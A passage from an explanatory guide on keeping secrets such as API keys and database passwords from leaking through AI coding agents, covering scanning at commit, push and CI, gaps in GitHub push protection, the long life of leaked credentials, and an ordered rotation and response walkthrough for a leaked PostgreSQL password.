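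| On a pull request | Merging into the main branch | Anyone who can read the branch can read it |
| In CI | Further copies and a longer exposure | The same, and a build log may contain it |
| In old history, transcripts and logs | Use by someone who hasn't found it yet | Strangers may have had it for months |

Scanning earlier is better, as Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* argues, though Sonar sells developer tools and has an interest in adding checks. Scanning everything the agent sends means handling far more text than scanning commits. The scanner should replace a suspected secret with a placeholder instead of stopping the agent, so that a false alarm causes little disruption.

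A Git hook can run the scanner automatically before each commit. GitLab's *gitleaks on your laptop* describes how the company does this on its employees' machines, partly because a token leaked from one repository can affect every project its owner can reach. An agent can also call a scanner itself, and *GitHub adds 37 new secret detectors in March* describes doing this through GitHub's MCP server. This is convenient, but a hook is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the agent deciding to scan. Git's `--no-verify` option skips the hook, so the agent should need approval to commit with that option.

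ironPeak recommends scanning in CI to catch secrets before they reach the remote repository. In most projects, though, CI starts after the push. In a public repository the secret is out by then, and the scan can only shorten the exposure. The same problem affects a rule that GitHub introduced in September, which GitHub's *Block pull requests with exposed secrets from merging* (2026) describes. It keeps a pull request from merging until someone resolves its alerts, but the branch is already on GitHub's servers.

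Build logs are a newer target for scanning. In November, GitHub began a public preview for enterprise customers that scans the logs of finished workflow runs (GitHub, 2026). The scan looks only for known provider formats and skips logs from before the customer turned it on. It sends no notifications, so someone has to open the alert list. It will miss the order test's connection string if the test prints it in CI.

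Secrets also leak outside code. GitGuardian found that 28% of its business customers' incidents in 2025 occurred only in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence, while just 4% appeared both there and in code. An agent that can post to a wiki or a ticket adds to this risk. If a team has time for only two checks, the best times to scan are at commit and at push, followed by a single scan of old history and transcripts.

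### GitHub push protection

When push protection recognises a secret, GitHub rejects the push and shows where the secret is. The developer can remove it or, in many setups, override the block by giving a reason. To remove it, the developer has to rewrite the unpublished commits that contain it, because if a new commit deletes the secret, the push still includes the older commit.

GitHub has quickly expanded the set of secrets it blocks by default. *Secret scanning pattern updates* (GitHub, 2026) lists 39 detectors that began blocking by default in March, including ones for Databricks and Shopify. *Secret scanning pattern updates and product improvements* (GitHub, 2026) lists further additions in April, including LangChain and Google Cloud. The default coverage still has gaps that matter for people who use coding agents.

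Secret scanners can miss keys from new AI providers because someone has to write a detector for each new key format. GitHub blocks pushes only once it can identify the format with confidence. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, but its key format first appears in GitHub's *Secret Protection expands default pattern support* (2025), among the additions for August and September. The same update added a detector for the AI company Cohere without push protection, so GitHub could report a leaked Cohere key but not block the push containing it.

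Push protection may also miss a forgotten key from years ago, because it covers only the most recent versions of a provider's tokens. Such a key is likely to have broad rights.

Passwords are the largest gap in push protection. GitHub is extending its new classifier to cover them, but as of October 2026 the feature was in private preview. An administrator has to turn it on, and each check will use paid credits even if it blocks nothing. For now, a developer who pushes the password `orders2026` to a personal public repository should expect no warning.

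GitHub's partner programme reduces the damage from leaked keys. When GitHub finds a partner's key in a public repository, it reports the key to the company that issued it, which can then revoke it. GitHub's *Secret scanning coverage updates* (2026) reports that Lovable, which makes an AI app builder, joined in August. The programme doesn't help with a team's own database password, because no outside company can revoke it.

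### Why leaked secrets keep working

GitGuardian regularly retests a set of secrets that it found and confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and just over 64% in January 2026. Its headline, that 64% of secrets leaked in 2022 remain valid, is too broad because the set includes only secrets that worked when GitGuardian found them. Only about one in twelve of the secrets still working in January 2025 stopped working during the year. At that rate, it would take nearly eight years for half of the rest to stop working.

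Sonar quotes a much more encouraging figure from Verizon, a median of 94 days to fix a secret leaked in a public repository. That figure probably covers only leaks that someone eventually fixed, because if 64% of secrets still work after more than three years, the median for all leaks must be longer than that.

Some of the surviving secrets must belong to abandoned accounts with nothing in them. GitGuardian has a convincing explanation for the others. Teams copy a credential into build systems, container images, CI settings and vendors' tools, and nobody knows what will break if they change it, while leaving it alone breaks nothing right away. Warnings from outside don't help much either. GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations about leaked private keys, and fewer than 10% responded.

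Many teams with thousands of alerts start with the secrets that a scanner has tested and found valid. GitGuardian reports that this approach misses 46% of critical secrets, because no automatic test exists for them. Database passwords and private keys are typical examples.

GitGuardian's numbers don't support treating every untestable secret as an emergency. Of 1.3 million such secrets among its customers, it rated 17,000 as critical and 80,000 as high risk, together about 7%. These ratings come from GitGuardian's own risk score, which it sells as the alternative. A small team can sort its alerts without a product by asking what each secret opens and who could have seen it. A password for a live database that anyone can reach from the internet would come first, whether or not it had been tested.

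### Responding in the right order

Deleting a leaked secret from a file leaves the copies in Git's history, forks and clones. Anyone who copied the secret still has it, and reading a public file leaves no trace that the owner can check. GitGuardian saw the same mistake with container registries that companies had left open by accident. Some closed the registry within weeks, but several of the exposed credentials still worked afterwards. The response should therefore start at the service that accepts the secret:

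1. Revoke and replace it, which together are called rotation. For a live system, it is usually best to create the new secret, move the programs to it and then revoke the old one. If the old secret is public and could do serious damage, revoke it immediately and accept an outage.
2. Check the usage logs, starting from the time of the leak and not the time of discovery. Look for new accounts and keys as well as downloads, because anything a thief created will keep working after the rotation. If the service kept no logs, the team can't conclude that nobody used the secret.
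3. Find the other copies. This is safer after revocation, because the team can type the old value into searches without exposing anything that works.
4. Clean the history if it is worth the trouble. ironPeak suggests the tools git-filter-repo and BFG Repo-Cleaner. Rewriting changes the identifiers of later commits, so colleagues have to replace their clones, and it can't reach copies that other people hold. It makes most sense when the commit also contains something nobody can revoke, such as customer data.
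5. Fix the cause, or the next session will leak the new secret in the same way.

### One database password, minute by minute

Suppose the order project is public, and the agent has written the live database's connection string, with the password `orders2026`, into a test file. The developer pushes the commit at 9:40 without reading that line. Push protection doesn't recognise the password. A colleague notices it at 10:00.

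| Time | What the team does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Writes down the commit and the time of the push, then limits the database's firewall to the application's own servers | Outsiders lose access before anyone has changed the password |
| 10:05 | Creates a new database account with a random password and only the rights the application needs | The old account stays active for now, so customers can still place orders |
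| 10:15 | Gives the application the new password, restarts it and checks that orders arrive | Any program that someone forgot will show up as an error in the next step |
| 10:22 | Disables the old account and closes its open connections | PostgreSQL doesn't disconnect existing sessions when an account changes |
| 10:25 | Reads the connection logs from 9:40 onwards | A stranger had 20 minutes or more |
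| 10:40 | Searches Git, transcripts, saved approvals, build logs and the wiki for the old password | Copies reveal other routes, and other programs that need the new password |
| 10:55 | Removes the password from the test file and decides whether to rewrite the history | The password no longer works, so this can wait |

A person should set the new password in a separate terminal, because setting it through the agent would put it in the same transcript as the old one. PostgreSQL's `\password` command prompts for the value without saving it in the command history. For the search at 10:40, `git log --all --oneline -S'orders2026'` lists the local commits that added or removed the string.

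If the logs show an unknown address reading the customer table at 9:52, the rotation has closed the leak, but the team still has a data breach to investigate. In the EU, it generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator. PostgreSQL may not log connections unless someone has turned that on, so the setting is worth checking before a leak.

To fix the cause of the leak, the team can give the agent a throwaway test database and add a scan before each commit. It can also make its passwords easier for scanners to detect. If every new password is `ordersdb_` followed by 32 random characters, a single custom rule in gitleaks or GitHub will match it almost anywhere, including inside a command.
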